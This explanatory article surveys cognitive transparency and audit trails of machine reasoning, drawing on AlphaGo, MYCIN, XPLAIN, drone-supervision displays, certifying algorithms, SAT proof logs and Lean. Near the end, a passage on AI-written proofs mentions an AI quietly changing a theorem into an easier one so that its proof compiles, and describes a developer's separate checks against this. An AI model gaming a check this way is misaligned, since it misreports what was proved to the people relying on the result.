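# Cognitive transparency: audit trails of machine reasoning and human trust in solutions reached by unfamiliar methods

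## What is cognitive transparency?

Cognitive transparency is the degree to which a person can understand a machine's reasoning and actions, even when the machine works through a problem in a way no person would. The term is used in the study of autonomous systems, which choose actions without step-by-step human instruction. People hesitate to accept an answer from an unfamiliar method, sometimes rightly. The proposal is that they can still validate the answer if they can follow an audit trail. An audit trail records the inputs, assumptions, intermediate steps and actions behind a conclusion so that someone else can examine it.

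### Move 37

A well-known example comes from the board game Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. AlphaGo combined a search through possible continuations with two neural networks. A neural network is a large mathematical function containing many numbers, which a computer adjusts using examples until the outputs are right. No programmer writes the rules it ends up applying. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* describes a "policy network" that selected moves and a "value network" that predicted the winner. The program learned first from human experts' games and then from games against versions of itself.

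In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) recalls that professional commentators at first thought AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game was a blunder, but about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it to win. Hassabis runs DeepMind, so this is the winning side's account. Fan Hui, the European champion, who had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo, said in a statement that Google Arts & Culture published that no experienced human would have played the move, and that AlphaGo had calculated a one in ten thousand chance that a player would choose it.

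The people watching could confirm that AlphaGo's move was legal. They could also try to work out the continuations themselves or wait for the result, though a strong player can win despite a poor move. The one-in-ten-thousand figure was of little help because it measures how far the move departed from human habit, not how good it was. AlphaGo also computed its chances of winning, but that number contains no step that a Go player could accept or dispute.

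Two games later, Lee played move 78, which DeepMind rates as just as improbable as move 37, and AlphaGo answered it badly. Inverse's *Why Lee Sedol Finally Beat Google's AlphaGo at Go* quotes Hassabis writing during the game that the program "thought it was doing well". He first placed the error at move 87, then corrected this to move 79, and said the program had not detected it at the time. Some of AlphaGo's moves in that game looked like mistakes to reporters, and this time AlphaGo lost. The strangeness of a move was therefore a poor guide to whether it was good or bad, and the program's own assessment gave no warning. IT Brew's *Where does AlphaGo go now* (2025) reports that the lead researcher, David Silver, cancelled the next day's outing so that the team could look for a bug, and they found none. They had complete access to the program, but no line of reasoning that they could read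 and find fault with.

### Two routes to trust

*Autonomous Horizons* (Zacharias, Rogers and colleagues, 2019), a report from the office of the US Air Force's chief scientist, distinguishes two ways a machine's thinking can become acceptable to the people who work with it. One is cognitive congruence, the degree to which human and machine correspond "in their underlying cognitive representations and processes". A congruent machine represents a problem and works through it as a person would.

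The report explains congruence in terms of frames, which are remembered structures that stand for familiar types of situation. A traffic jam means being late for work on the morning commute, but late for dinner on the way to a restaurant. Two teammates who share a frame can interpret the same event in the same way, or reach the same meaning from different but related events. They can also disagree, but about the same situation, so they have something to resolve. Without a shared frame, they may not notice that they understand events differently. As an example, the report cites the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who foresaw trouble between self-driving cars and pedestrians who expect every driver to follow the unwritten rules of the road.

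The other route is cognitive transparency, which Zacharias and colleagues define as the degree to which the system's reasoning and actions are "intelligible and obvious to the human, even if there is little cognitive congruence". Their central claim is that transparency lets a person follow and validate the machine's reasoning "audit trail", and that it will contribute to trust even where the machine's approach differs from the human one. Transparency consists of understanding how the system works in general and being able to trace any single decision, which they call traceability.

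The report cites research in which people trusted systems more the better they understood them, including studies of the F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance. But in its own historical example, ELIZA, understanding would have reduced trust. Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program imitated a psychoanalyst by matching and substituting patterns of words, and many users credited it with abilities it did not have. The report also warns designers against systems that seem too human-like, which it describes as "too much transparency". That description fits poorly with its definitions, since ELIZA seemed human because users could not see how it worked.

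### Barriers to trust

Zacharias and colleagues took several of the obstacles they want to overcome from an earlier study of autonomy by the Defense Science Board (2016), a committee that independently advises the US Secretary of Defense. The Air Force report rewords most of the Board's list and ends with a different item.

| Defense Science Board | Zacharias and colleagues | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
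| Lack of human-analog sensing and thinking | Lack of analogical "thinking" | The machine perceives or solves the problem unlike a person |
| Lack of self- or environmental awareness | The same | The machine does not detect its own faults, or conditions outside its design |
| Low observability, predictability, directability and auditability | Low transparency and traceability | People cannot see, foresee, correct or reconstruct what it does |
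| Low mutual understanding of common goals | The same | Person and machine pursue different ends |
| Ineffective interfaces | Non-natural communications interfaces | Communication is slow or loses nuance |
| Systems that learn | Lack of applicable training and exercises | For the Board, the machine changes after its tests; for the Air Force, people have too little practice with it |

The top row is the problem of move 37. The Board gives two reasons for the difference. A machine may have sensors and data that its human teammates lack, and so start from different assumptions about its surroundings. Some algorithms also reach decisions in a very different way from humans. Zacharias and colleagues add that this troubles people because the unfamiliar approach may be faulty or unvalidated.

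An audit trail addresses the third row. The Board calls a machine auditable if it can afterwards produce an "immutable, comprehensible record" of why it decided and acted as it did. The Air Force report also calls for people to understand a decision while they are working alongside the machine. The Board was less sure about the effect on trust, and its members say that one difficult question they grappled with was whether trust would rise if every system carried a "black box" audit trail. Three years later, the Air Force report answered that question with a design principle based on the studies mentioned above.

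### Why more trust is not the goal

Trust is a person's attitude towards a machine, while trustworthiness is a property of the machine, and the two don't necessarily go together. Zacharias and colleagues use a common definition from research on organisations, in which trust means being willing to be vulnerable to another party's actions because you expect it to do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control it. The Board lists competence, reliability and integrity among the ingredients of trustworthiness.

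The Air Force report includes a diagram with the system's reliability on the horizontal axis and the person's trust on the vertical axis. High trust in a reliable system is appropriate, and so is low trust in an unreliable one. The other two quadrants represent errors, which are overtrust, where a person relies on a system that does not merit it, and undertrust, where a person leaves a good system unused.

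Overtrust has produced the more dramatic failures. A DC-10 landing at Kennedy Airport in New York touched down about halfway along the runway and about 50 knots too fast, probably because of a faulty automatic throttle. The crew were apparently not watching their airspeed. In 2016 a driver died when his Tesla Model S, on autopilot, failed to identify a tractor trailer across its path. He was reportedly watching a film. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the truck driver for failing to yield, but it also cited the car driver's overreliance on the automation and a design that allowed him to disengage from driving for so long. More trust in the equipment would have made matters worse in both cases.

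The aim is therefore calibrated trust, which matches how reliable the system is in the situation at hand. AlphaGo won the match 4–1, and a spectator who set their confidence by that record would have been about right on average but wrong at move 79. The main attraction of an audit trail is that it describes the case in front of the reader, while a track record describes a class of cases. Some researchers doubt that people need such a trail. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has asked how important it is that one's taxi driver be interpretable. To calibrate trust, a trail has to lower confidence when the reasoning is bad as readily as it raises confidence when the reasoning is good, so higher trust among its readers would not prove that it works.

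### What an audit trail may contain

Another DC-10 accident in the Air Force report explains why a list of reasoning steps is not enough. Someone entered incorrect navigation data into a computer on the ground, the flight crew loaded the data into the aircraft, and the navigation system steered the aircraft into Mount Erebus in Antarctica. The system followed its programmed route, so an investigator who checked only its calculations might have found nothing wrong with them. A fuller trail may include:

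- inputs, such as sensor readings, documents and data from other computers, with a note of where each came from;
- assumptions, among them the goal that the system is pursuing and the conditions under which its designers expect it to work (the Defense Science Board traces many airliner accidents of the 1990s to crews who had one goal, such as staying on the approach path, while the flight computer had another, such as breaking off the landing);
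- intermediate steps, meaning the options the system considered, the rules or estimates it applied to them, and the partial results;
- actions, including any commands that the system sent to other software.

The record can take several forms. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) lists ordinary text, symbols, runnable programs, and logs of a system's calls to outside tools, which an examiner can replay to check whether the claimed results match what happened. Much of the current debate concerns text. Assistants such as ChatGPT run on language models, which are neural networks that learn from large amounts of writing to predict what comes next. A model's chain of thought is the text it writes while working towards an answer.

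There is a technical reason to think that a model's written reasoning can be part of its computation. A standard language model performs a fixed number of sequential steps to produce each small piece of text, so it cannot calculate for longer when a problem needs more steps. However, it can write out a partial result and read it back as input, spreading a long calculation over many rounds. Nwadike and colleagues base their case for examining written reasoning partly on this argument. The argument shows that a chain of thought can carry the computation, but not that it does so in a particular case.

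A complete trail can also be hard to read. A full log of AlphaGo's search would list every position the program examined, and no spectator could have read it during the game. Legibility is how easily the intended reader can follow and check a trail. Shortening a trail usually makes it more legible, but a person or program must decide what to leave out.

### Validity and faithfulness

Even when a trail is complete and short enough to read, its reader may want to know whether the steps support the conclusion (validity) or whether they actually produced it (faithfulness). Nwadike and colleagues call a trace valid when each step is correct under the rules of its field and the steps agree with one another and with the conclusion. They call it faithful when it reflects the intermediate information that the model relied on.

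Simple arithmetic shows the difference between a valid audit trail and a faithful one. Suppose a machine simplifies 16/64 by striking out the 6 in the numerator and the denominator, which leaves 1/4, the right answer. If its trail reads "divide top and bottom by 16", the trail is valid because every step is correct and the conclusion follows, but it is unfaithful because the machine never did that division. If the trail reads "strike out the sixes", it faithfully reports what the machine did, but it is invalid because striking out matching digits is not a sound way to simplify fractions.

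Which of the two trails is more useful depends on what the reader wants to know. The one about division proves that 16/64 equals 1/4, and the proof holds wherever it came from. (A certificate, which is evidence that lets a simple checker confirm an answer without knowing how it was found, works for the same reason.) But a reader who concludes from this trail that the machine can simplify fractions will be wrong about 36/64, where striking out the sixes gives 3/4 instead of the correct 9/16. The reader could have foreseen that error from the trail about striking out digits, even though that trail doesn't prove that 16/64 equals 1/4.

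The two properties also call for different tests. An examiner can check validity using only the trail and the rules of the subject, by redoing the arithmetic, running a proof through a proof checker, or replaying the tool calls. Where no mechanical check exists, Nwadike and colleagues accept human or automated grading against a set of criteria, but they want researchers to treat it as weaker evidence. Testing faithfulness also requires access to the machine. Nwadike and colleagues propose altering a step that ought to matter and seeing whether the answer changes accordingly. For example, an examiner might change "64 divided by 16 is 4" to "64 divided by 16 is 5" and let the machine continue from there. If it then answers 1/5, the written line affected the answer. If it still answers 1/4, the line may have had no effect, but the machine may also have noticed the false step and corrected it,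 so a single unchanged answer is inconclusive.

Nwadike and colleagues hold that validity is the property that most directly supports claims about a system's reasoning ability. The fraction example suggests a limit to that view, since a machine with no sound method can supply a valid trail for an answer it reached by luck. AlphaGo's games contain both kinds of mismatch. A Go expert can now give a sound justification for move 37, but AlphaGo may have reached the move by different reasoning. In the fourth game, AlphaGo's favourable estimate of its position did guide its play, but the estimate was wrong.

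## How have working systems shown their reasoning to users?

In the 1970s, programmers built expert systems that users could question about their reasoning. An expert system solves problems in a narrow field by applying rules that specialists have supplied. One of the best known was MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built to help doctors identify the organism behind a serious infection and choose drugs to treat it. According to *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, the designers planned for explanations from the start because they wanted doctors to accept the program's decisions and learn from them.

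MYCIN's rules came from medical experts, so it had some cognitive congruence with its users, but its designers did not try to reproduce a doctor's train of thought. Scott and colleagues require only that the program and the expert use similar knowledge to reach similar answers, so the program can use that knowledge in a different order.

### MYCIN's chain of rules

If an organism is round and gram-negative (a result of a standard laboratory stain), one MYCIN rule gives "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it belongs to the genus *Neisseria*. The 0.8 is a certainty factor, which measures how strongly one should believe the conclusion if the conditions are definitely true. The programmers built the rules from a library of 60 basic functions and wrote an English template for each, so the program could translate its rules, including those added later, into readable sentences.

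MYCIN worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it collected the rules for inferring its identity and tried them in turn. When a rule depended on an unknown fact, finding that fact became a new goal, and MYCIN looked for rules that would settle it or asked the doctor. It recorded each goal in a history tree, along with the questions it had asked the doctor, the rules it had tried, and why any rule had failed. The doctor could type WHY to move up the tree from a question to the goal it served, or HOW to move down from a conclusion to the rules or answers behind it.

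Scott and colleagues print part of a MYCIN consultation in which the fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY, and MYCIN displays rule 37. The organism is already known to be gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to live with or without oxygen). If the infection did not begin in hospital, there is strong evidence that the organism belongs to the family Enterobacteriaceae. The doctor types WHY again and gets rule 3, which uses the organism's family to work out its identity. The doctor then types HOW and the number of the line about oxygen. MYCIN cites rule 27, which gave 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic (living without oxygen). When the doctor asks the same about the gram stain, MYCIN replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question the doctor had answered.

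In one example, a doctor asks how MYCIN knows that an organism is *E. coli*. The program lists three rules, with the cumulative certainty after each one (0.47, 0.55 and 0.74), and adds that the doctor had proposed *E. coli* at question 9 with a certainty of 0.3. The doctor can therefore distinguish the program's own inferences from what the doctor had already suggested. Doctors could also ask why MYCIN had ruled something out, and it would report which condition had blocked the relevant rule.

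A trace of this kind is close to faithful by construction, because MYCIN printed the same rules it had applied. The exception is the interpreter, the part of the program that decides which rule to try next. MYCIN could read its own rules but not the interpreter's code, so the programmers built their own understanding of the interpreter into the explanation routines. Any mistake in that understanding would have carried over into the explanations.

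### What a rule leaves out

William Clancey found the limits of these traces when he tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students through a tutoring program called GUIDON. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, he recalls being surprised by how little the explanation facility could help a student.

His simplest example is a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, and doctors avoid drugs that change the body in such ways. MYCIN contained only the child's age and the instruction not to prescribe. A user could find out which rule the program had applied and which goal it served, but not the reason for the rule. The reason matters in unusual cases. If a child would otherwise die, a doctor may still give tetracycline, but has to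 know that the danger is stained teeth to weigh one harm against the other.

Other rules were misleading even though MYCIN reported them accurately. One required that the patient be over 17 and an alcoholic. The rule's author had included the age condition so that MYCIN would not ask about alcoholism in children, who are presumably not alcoholics, but a student might infer that alcohol affects the risk of infection differently in adults. The certainty factors could also mislead, because Clancey writes that in rules about causes they generally mixed how probable a diagnosis was with how important it was to consider when choosing treatment. A reader who saw 0.4 beside an organism could not tell how much of that number reflected the organism's probability and how much reflected the danger of missing it.

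MYCIN also could not explain its strategy, the plan behind the order of its steps. It tried rules in numerical order, the order in which people had entered them. If it asked about alcoholism before steroids, the accurate explanation could be that rule 535 comes before rule 543. The order of conditions within a rule often had a medical rationale, such as establishing that the patient has meningitis before considering whether bacteria caused it. But the rule's author had not recorded that rationale, so MYCIN could not display it. A doctor could check whether each conclusion followed from the rules, but had no help in judging the rules themselves.

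Clancey found that doctors, when asked for the missing reasons, often could not say why a rule they followed was correct, or justified it so slowly and tentatively that they clearly had not consciously reasoned it through. The intermediate steps are the same from one patient to the next, so an experienced doctor does not need to repeat them. Clancey also did not think programmers could simply rewrite the rules as chains of causes. For instance, doctors often cannot observe how an organism entered the body, so they infer it from the diagnosis afterwards. A program that tried to diagnose by following the chain of causes from the beginning would have to assume many of the steps.

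Adding reasons to a trace can therefore make it more informative without making it more faithful. A false reason can also be helpful. Medical students learned that a low level of glucose in the fluid around the brain suggests bacterial meningitis because "bacteria eat glucose". Biological research has discredited that explanation, but Clancey notes that it remains a good way to remember the rule.

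Clancey later became more cautious about what justifications achieve. In the 1970s his group had thought of a rule's justification as objective documentation of why the rule was correct. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) calls such descriptions post-hoc design rationales, which help people interpret and improve a rule but do not prove it right. As a student he had labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows". More than a decade later, he decided that a better label would have described the rules as representations of what three named doctors knew.

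### XPLAIN's recorded reasons

The Digitalis Advisor, a program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had the same gap. It recommended doses of digitalis, a heart drug made from foxglove and poisonous at doses not much higher than the effective one. *XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) describes how an early version generated explanations by translating its own code into English. For a patient with myxedema, a thyroid disorder, the output stated that the program had set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67 and added myxedema to its "reasons of reduction". This was accurate, but much of the explanation described record-keeping that would puzzle a doctor, and it never plainly stated that the program was going to lower the dose.

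In the spring of 1979 Swartout asked medical students and fellows to run the program and say aloud any questions they had. He did no formal analysis, but the transcripts suggested that users wanted to know how the program calculated something, why an action was reasonable, and what its questions meant. One user could not tell whether "stable" kidney function included function that was abnormal but unchanging. A translation of the code could answer only questions about method. Swartout compares the program to a cook who follows a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. The programmer knew the medical reasons when writing the code, but the code did not include them because the program could run without them.

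One remedy is for programmers to write an explanation by hand for each part of the program. Swartout objects that someone can later change the code and forget the text, which leaves an explanation of something the program no longer does. His own solution, XPLAIN, was to have a second program write the Digitalis Advisor and keep a record of why it wrote each part. It drew on two separate bodies of knowledge:

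- a domain model, which contained facts about causes, for example that low potassium and high digitalis both make parts of the heart more likely to take over its rhythm, which can lead to a fatal disturbance called ventricular fibrillation;
- domain principles, which were general methods, for example that if a patient has a condition that adds to a drug's dangerous effects, the doctor should give less of the drug.

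XPLAIN began with the goal of administering digitalis and broke it into smaller goals, one of which was to anticipate poisoning. It then searched the domain model for findings that could combine with digitalis to cause something dangerous. In Swartout's example, it found low potassium and high calcium. For each, it wrote a step that checks the patient's level and reduces the dose if necessary, and it stored the facts and the principle that had led to that step.

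When the finished Advisor asked for a patient's potassium level and the user typed "why?", it could retrieve this record. It replied that it was anticipating poisoning, described how low potassium and digitalis each affect the heart's rhythm, and said it would therefore reduce the dose if potassium was low. Its explanation for then asking about calcium was shorter and noted the similarity to potassium, because the program kept track of what it had already explained.

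XPLAIN's justifications faithfully report how a step came to be in the program, whereas MYCIN's traces report which steps the program carried out for a particular patient. The justifications also reproduce any mistake in the domain model. If someone had entered a false fact about potassium, XPLAIN would have written the wrong check and supplied a coherent reason for it. The causal model did not account for numerical weights, which the developer had to supply, so a doctor might learn why the dose should fall but not why it should fall by a particular amount.

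### An experiment with auditors

Swartout compared his new explanations with the old ones and judged the new ones superior. Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, noted that there was little evidence that explanations changed users' beliefs. They asked 20 practising auditors to evaluate the conclusions of a simulated expert system that diagnosed problems in an audit. The system offered roughly what MYCIN printed (traces of its reasoning), what XPLAIN added (justifications) and what Clancey found missing from MYCIN (accounts of its strategy).

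Explanations made the system's advice more acceptable to the auditors, and justifications changed their attitudes the most. This supports Clancey and Swartout's view that users want more than a list of rules. But the experiment had only 20 participants and used a simulation. It also measured acceptance rather than appropriate reliance, so an auditor who accepted bad advice because it came with a good reason would count as a success. Ye and Johnson expect their findings to apply in other fields where decisions have serious consequences and are hard to verify, but a persuasive, mistaken justification would also be hardest to detect in those fields.

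A larger study, *The differential use and effect of knowledge-based system explanations* (Arnold, Clark and colleagues, 2006), used a working system instead of a simulation. The 64 senior and 82 junior insolvency professionals who took part followed the system's recommendations more often when explanations were available, but this too measures acceptance.

### Displays for supervising machines

A doctor using MYCIN could stop at any question and type WHY, but someone supervising a group of drones may have to decide within seconds while the drones keep moving. Engineers in this field usually ask what a display should show continuously, and they start from research on situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening around them. The first volume of *Autonomous Horizons*, published in 2015 by the office of the Air Force's chief scientist, Mica Endsley, describes three levels of situation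 awareness. Level 1 is having the data, level 2 is understanding what the data mean for one's goals, and level 3 is projecting what will happen next. The volume warns that people lose situation awareness when automation does the work, and it calls for machines to communicate at all three levels instead of reporting only their status.

Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency*, used these levels to specify what a machine should disclose about itself. At level 1 it shows its current state, goals and planned actions. At level 2 it shows the reasoning behind the plan, including the constraints it considered. At level 3 it shows the outcome it predicts, how likely the plan is to succeed and how uncertain the prediction is. For example, a drone searching for a missing hiker might show at level 1 that it is flying to the northern ridge, at level 2 that it chose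 the ridge because fog covers the valley, and at level 3 that it will probably arrive with enough fuel for a short search but that the wind is uncertain. An operator who knows that the fog is lifting can see from the level 2 information that the plan depends on the fog.

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado et al., 2016) tested this model with people who directed several unmanned vehicles. A software agent recommended plans, some of them wrong, and its display showed level 1 information, levels 1 and 2, or all three. With more information, people trusted the agent more and were better at accepting good recommendations and rejecting bad ones, and their workload and response times did not increase. Because the agent was sometimes wrong, this is stronger evidence than the experiment with auditors, which recorded only whether people found the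 advice acceptable.

Other experiments have mostly had similar results. A systematic review by van de Merwe and colleagues, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (2022), found that transparency generally improved operators' awareness and performance without adding to their workload, at least where people respond to a machine's proposals or supervise it. But results varied with the task, the type of machine, and how well designers had integrated the extra information into the main display. Participants in these controlled experiments also did not face the consequences of a real failure.

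### The F-16's automatic recovery

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it takes control, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. The pilot may be disoriented or unconscious, so the system cannot wait for anyone to approve its reasoning.

In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons and colleagues (2016) studied test pilots' trust in the system. Trust depended on the system not interrupting pilots when they were in no danger, on its recovery manoeuvre resembling what a pilot would choose, and on training in which pilots could see the system work and verify that it was reliable. Zacharias and colleagues cite research on this system when they argue that people trust what they understand, but the case supports audit trails less clearly than their argument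 suggests. A manoeuvre that pilots would have flown themselves shows congruence, at least in the machine's actions, and a demonstration that the system works is closer to a track record than to a trace of its reasoning.

Lyons and colleagues later compared pilots with different amounts of flying experience. Novices reported about as much trust in the system as experienced pilots, but a greater potential for complacency. Pilots who report the same trust in a system can therefore differ in how carefully they would watch it.

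### How much to show, and when

MYCIN's designers let users decide how much to read. Each WHY or HOW revealed one more step, and a doctor in a hurry could ignore both. But users may not ask. *An empirical investigation of the effect of variations in expert system explanation*, a dissertation that compared optional explanations with automatic ones, found signs that requiring even a single keystroke could affect whether users looked at an explanation. A user who needs a warning may also not suspect there is anything to ask about.

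Showing everything automatically also has drawbacks. The 2015 Air Force volume lists among the known problems of automation that decision aids often slow people down and improve their accuracy less than designers had hoped. Mercado's participants avoided this problem, but the mixed results in van de Merwe's review suggest that designers cannot count on avoiding it. The placement of the extra information may matter as much as the amount.

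The right amount of explanation also depends on what the reader already knows. Clancey points out that a causal explanation has no natural end. The reason for the tetracycline rule, for example, leads from teeth to bone and eventually to chemistry. Most people are satisfied when the explanation reaches something familiar, so few would ask why black teeth are undesirable. XPLAIN applied a simple version of this idea when it shortened its explanation of calcium for someone who had just read about potassium.

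Experience also affects when people consult explanations. In the study by Arnold and colleagues, junior professionals used general explanations more while entering information, and senior ones more often consulted explanations of the system's recommendation afterwards. An F-16 pilot can do neither while the aircraft is pulling up, so the pilot has to learn how the system decides during training and can get an explanation of a particular recovery only once out of danger.

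## Can an answer be checked without knowing how it was found?

MYCIN, XPLAIN and the displays for drone operators all explained to people how a machine had reached its decision. For some problems, people don't need an explanation if the program supplies a certificate that a simple checker can confirm. The program's method may be as unfamiliar as AlphaGo's, or even contain mistakes, but the user can still rely on any answer that passes the check.

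### Certifying algorithms

*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) begins with a user who gives a program an input *x* and gets back an output *y*. Ordinarily the user cannot tell whether *y* is correct or a bug has corrupted it. A certifying algorithm also returns a witness, or certificate, *w*. A separate and usually much simpler program, the checker, examines *x*, *y* and *w* and accepts *y* only if *w* proves that it is correct for *x*.

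Suppose a program reports that 18 is the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198, meaning the largest whole number that divides both without a remainder. A user can easily confirm that 18 divides both, since 252 is 14 × 18 and 198 is 11 × 18, but a larger number might divide them too. The program therefore adds a certificate:

18 = 4 × 252 − 5 × 198

The arithmetic is right, because 1,008 − 990 = 18. Any whole number that divides both 252 and 198 must also divide 4 × 252 and 5 × 198, and therefore their difference, 18. No number larger than 18 divides 18, so 18 is the greatest common divisor.

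The program may have found the multipliers with the extended Euclidean algorithm. The algorithm divides 252 by 198, leaving 54, then 198 by 54, leaving 36, then 54 by 36, leaving 18, which divides 36 exactly. Working back through the remainders gives 4 and −5. If the program had guessed the multipliers instead, the argument about *d* would be just as strong. A faulty program that answered 9 could not have produced a certificate, because every sum of a multiple of 252 and a multiple of 198 is a multiple of 18.

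A certificate is therefore valid but not faithful, since we cannot tell from the numbers 4 and −5 how the program works. This matters less here than it did for the machine that struck out matching digits, because the program's next answer will come with its own certificate.

Certificates can also show that an answer is the best possible. In one of McConnell and colleagues' examples, a program has to choose as many lines as it can from a network of 12 points, with no two sharing a point. It finds five. To rule out six, it labels four of the points 1 and three of them 2, so that every line in the network either touches a point labelled 1 or joins two points labelled 2. At most four of the chosen lines can touch points labelled 1, and at most one can join two of the three points labelled 2. Finding such labels takes a complicated algorithm, but the checker only has to inspect the lines and count.

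The idea became a design principle after a bug in LEDA, a software library run by Mehlhorn and Näher, who co-wrote the paper. From 1991 LEDA included a test of whether a network is planar, meaning that it can be drawn on a flat sheet without any lines crossing. In 1993 a researcher sent them a network that the program had classified as non-planar, along with a drawing of it without crossings. They took some days to find the error. The algorithm was correct, but the programmer had implemented it incorrectly, and users had trusted the program partly because of the algorithm's reputation.

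The corrected program justified both possible answers. For a planar network, it returned a way of drawing it. For a non-planar one, it identified a part with one of two forms that cannot be drawn without crossing lines, such as five points all connected to one another. A theorem guarantees that every non-planar network contains one of these forms, but to check the answer, the user only needs to understand why a network containing one cannot be planar. The first version was much slower than the old program on large networks, and the developers took some time to write one that was equally fast.

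McConnell and colleagues know of more than 100 certifying algorithms. They also prove that any deterministic program can be made certifying in a weak sense, although the construction is artificial and requires a formal proof that the program is correct. Programs that use random choices and accept a small chance of error are harder to certify. When a check fails, the user has to reject both the answer and the certificate, even if only the certificate is wrong.

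Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues point out in *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* that the user still has to trust the checker, but nothing else, and that the checker is usually simple enough for existing tools to prove it correct. Those tools often can't prove the original program correct.

### Proof logs from logic solvers

A logic solver receives a list of conditions on variables that can be true or false, and looks for values that satisfy all the conditions at once. Consider these four, which logicians call clauses:

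- *a* or *b*
- *a* or not *b*
- not *a* or *c*
- not *a* or not *c*

If a solver finds values that work, those values are the certificate, and anyone can check them by substituting them into the clauses. If it reports that no such values exist, it has to supply a different kind of certificate. A user could try all eight combinations of three variables, but 100 variables have more than 10³⁰ combinations.

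The solver can instead write a proof log, a list of new clauses that follow from the earlier ones and end in a contradiction. For the four clauses above, the log first adds the clause "*a*". The checker tests this by supposing that *a* is false. The first clause then requires *b* to be true and the second requires it to be false, so *a* must be true. The checker adds "*a*" to the list. The third clause now requires *c* to be true and the fourth requires it to be false. The checker reached this contradiction without supposing anything, so no values can satisfy all four clauses.

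The solver may have tried many dead ends before it settled on *a* as a useful step, and its reasons for trying *a* may have been poor, but neither affects whether the proof is valid. The checker only has to confirm each line, and it can do that without knowing the solver's strategy.

### A 200-terabyte proof

In 2016 a proof log settled whether all the positive whole numbers can be divided into two groups so that neither group contains a complete Pythagorean triple. A Pythagorean triple is a set of three positive whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, in which the squares of the first two add up to the square of the third. The mathematician Ronald Graham had offered a prize for the answer more than two decades earlier.

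Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) proved in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* that the positive whole numbers cannot be divided into two groups so that neither contains a Pythagorean triple, such as 3, 4, 5. A solver can represent each number with a variable that is true if the number is in the first group and false if it is in the second. The triple 3, 4, 5 gives two clauses, one requiring at least one of its three variables to be true and the other requiring at least one to be false. If no division works for the numbers up to some limit, none can work for all of them, so a finite list of clauses is enough.

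The solver split the problem into many cases and ran on 800 processor cores for about two days. The resulting proof was almost 200 terabytes. Heule and colleagues checked it and published a compressed certificate of 68 gigabytes, from which anyone can reconstruct the proof and check it again.

The program that checked the proof could have had a bug of its own. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) therefore describes a second check, using a formally verified checker. A solver produced the proof again in 508 days of processor time. Converting it to a more detailed format, which filled 389 terabytes, took another 871 days. The checker needed only 12 minutes to confirm that the million cases covered every possibility, but 2,608 days to confirm that each case was impossible. Checking the proof took about five times as long as finding it. The checking was simple in the sense that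 each step required almost no understanding, and the checker never used more than 67 megabytes of memory.

Even this check confirms the answer only if the clauses correctly express the original question. If a programmer had mistakenly listed 4, 5 and 6 as a Pythagorean triple, the solver might have found a contradiction that depended on that error, and the checker would have accepted the proof. Someone has to compare the clauses, or the short program that generates them, with the definition of a triple.

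### What a proof assistant checks

Most mathematics is awkward to express in true-or-false clauses. Mathematicians can use a proof assistant instead, which is a program that checks definitions, theorems and proofs written in a more expressive formal language. Much of the recent work by AI uses one called Lean. If Lean accepts a proof, a reader still has to trust:

- the kernel, a small core program that checks every step. Other software, including a language model, can help to write the proof without anyone having to trust it. Independent programs can also recheck the result, and Lean's website reports the launch in 2026 of a public benchmark for them.
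- the axioms, which are the statements that Lean accepts without proof. Most mathematics in Lean needs only three standard ones, but an author can add more, and someone who added the theorem itself as an axiom could prove it in one line. Lean also has a keyword, "sorry", that stands in for a missing proof.
- the translation of the theorem into Lean's language. Lean checks that the proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the formal statement means what its reader thinks it means.

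Subtraction shows how a translation into Lean can go wrong. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so 3 − 5 equals 0 when Lean treats both as natural numbers. An author who writes that *a* − *b* is never less than zero, and forgets that Lean is treating *a* and *b* as natural numbers, will get a correct proof of a claim that is false in ordinary arithmetic.

In *Updates* (gasstationmanager, 2026), a developer of formal proofs warns that newcomers may trust an AI-written proof as soon as it compiles, meaning Lean has processed the file without an error. The developer keeps the theorem statements in a separate folder and checks the finished proofs against them with two tools, SafeVerify and Comparator. This prevents an AI from quietly changing a theorem into one that is easier to prove. A person still has to read the statements and the definitions they depend on, but these are usually much shorter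 than the proofs.

### Proofs written by AI

Language models can write plausible proofs that are wrong. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, by Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, gives this as a reason to have models write proofs in a language such as Lean, where a program can reject the bad attempts. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof was trained by attempting proofs in Lean and learning from those that Lean accepted. In 2024, AlphaProof and a separate geometry program together reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. People had translated the problems into Lean beforehand, so AlphaProof did not choose what it had to prove.

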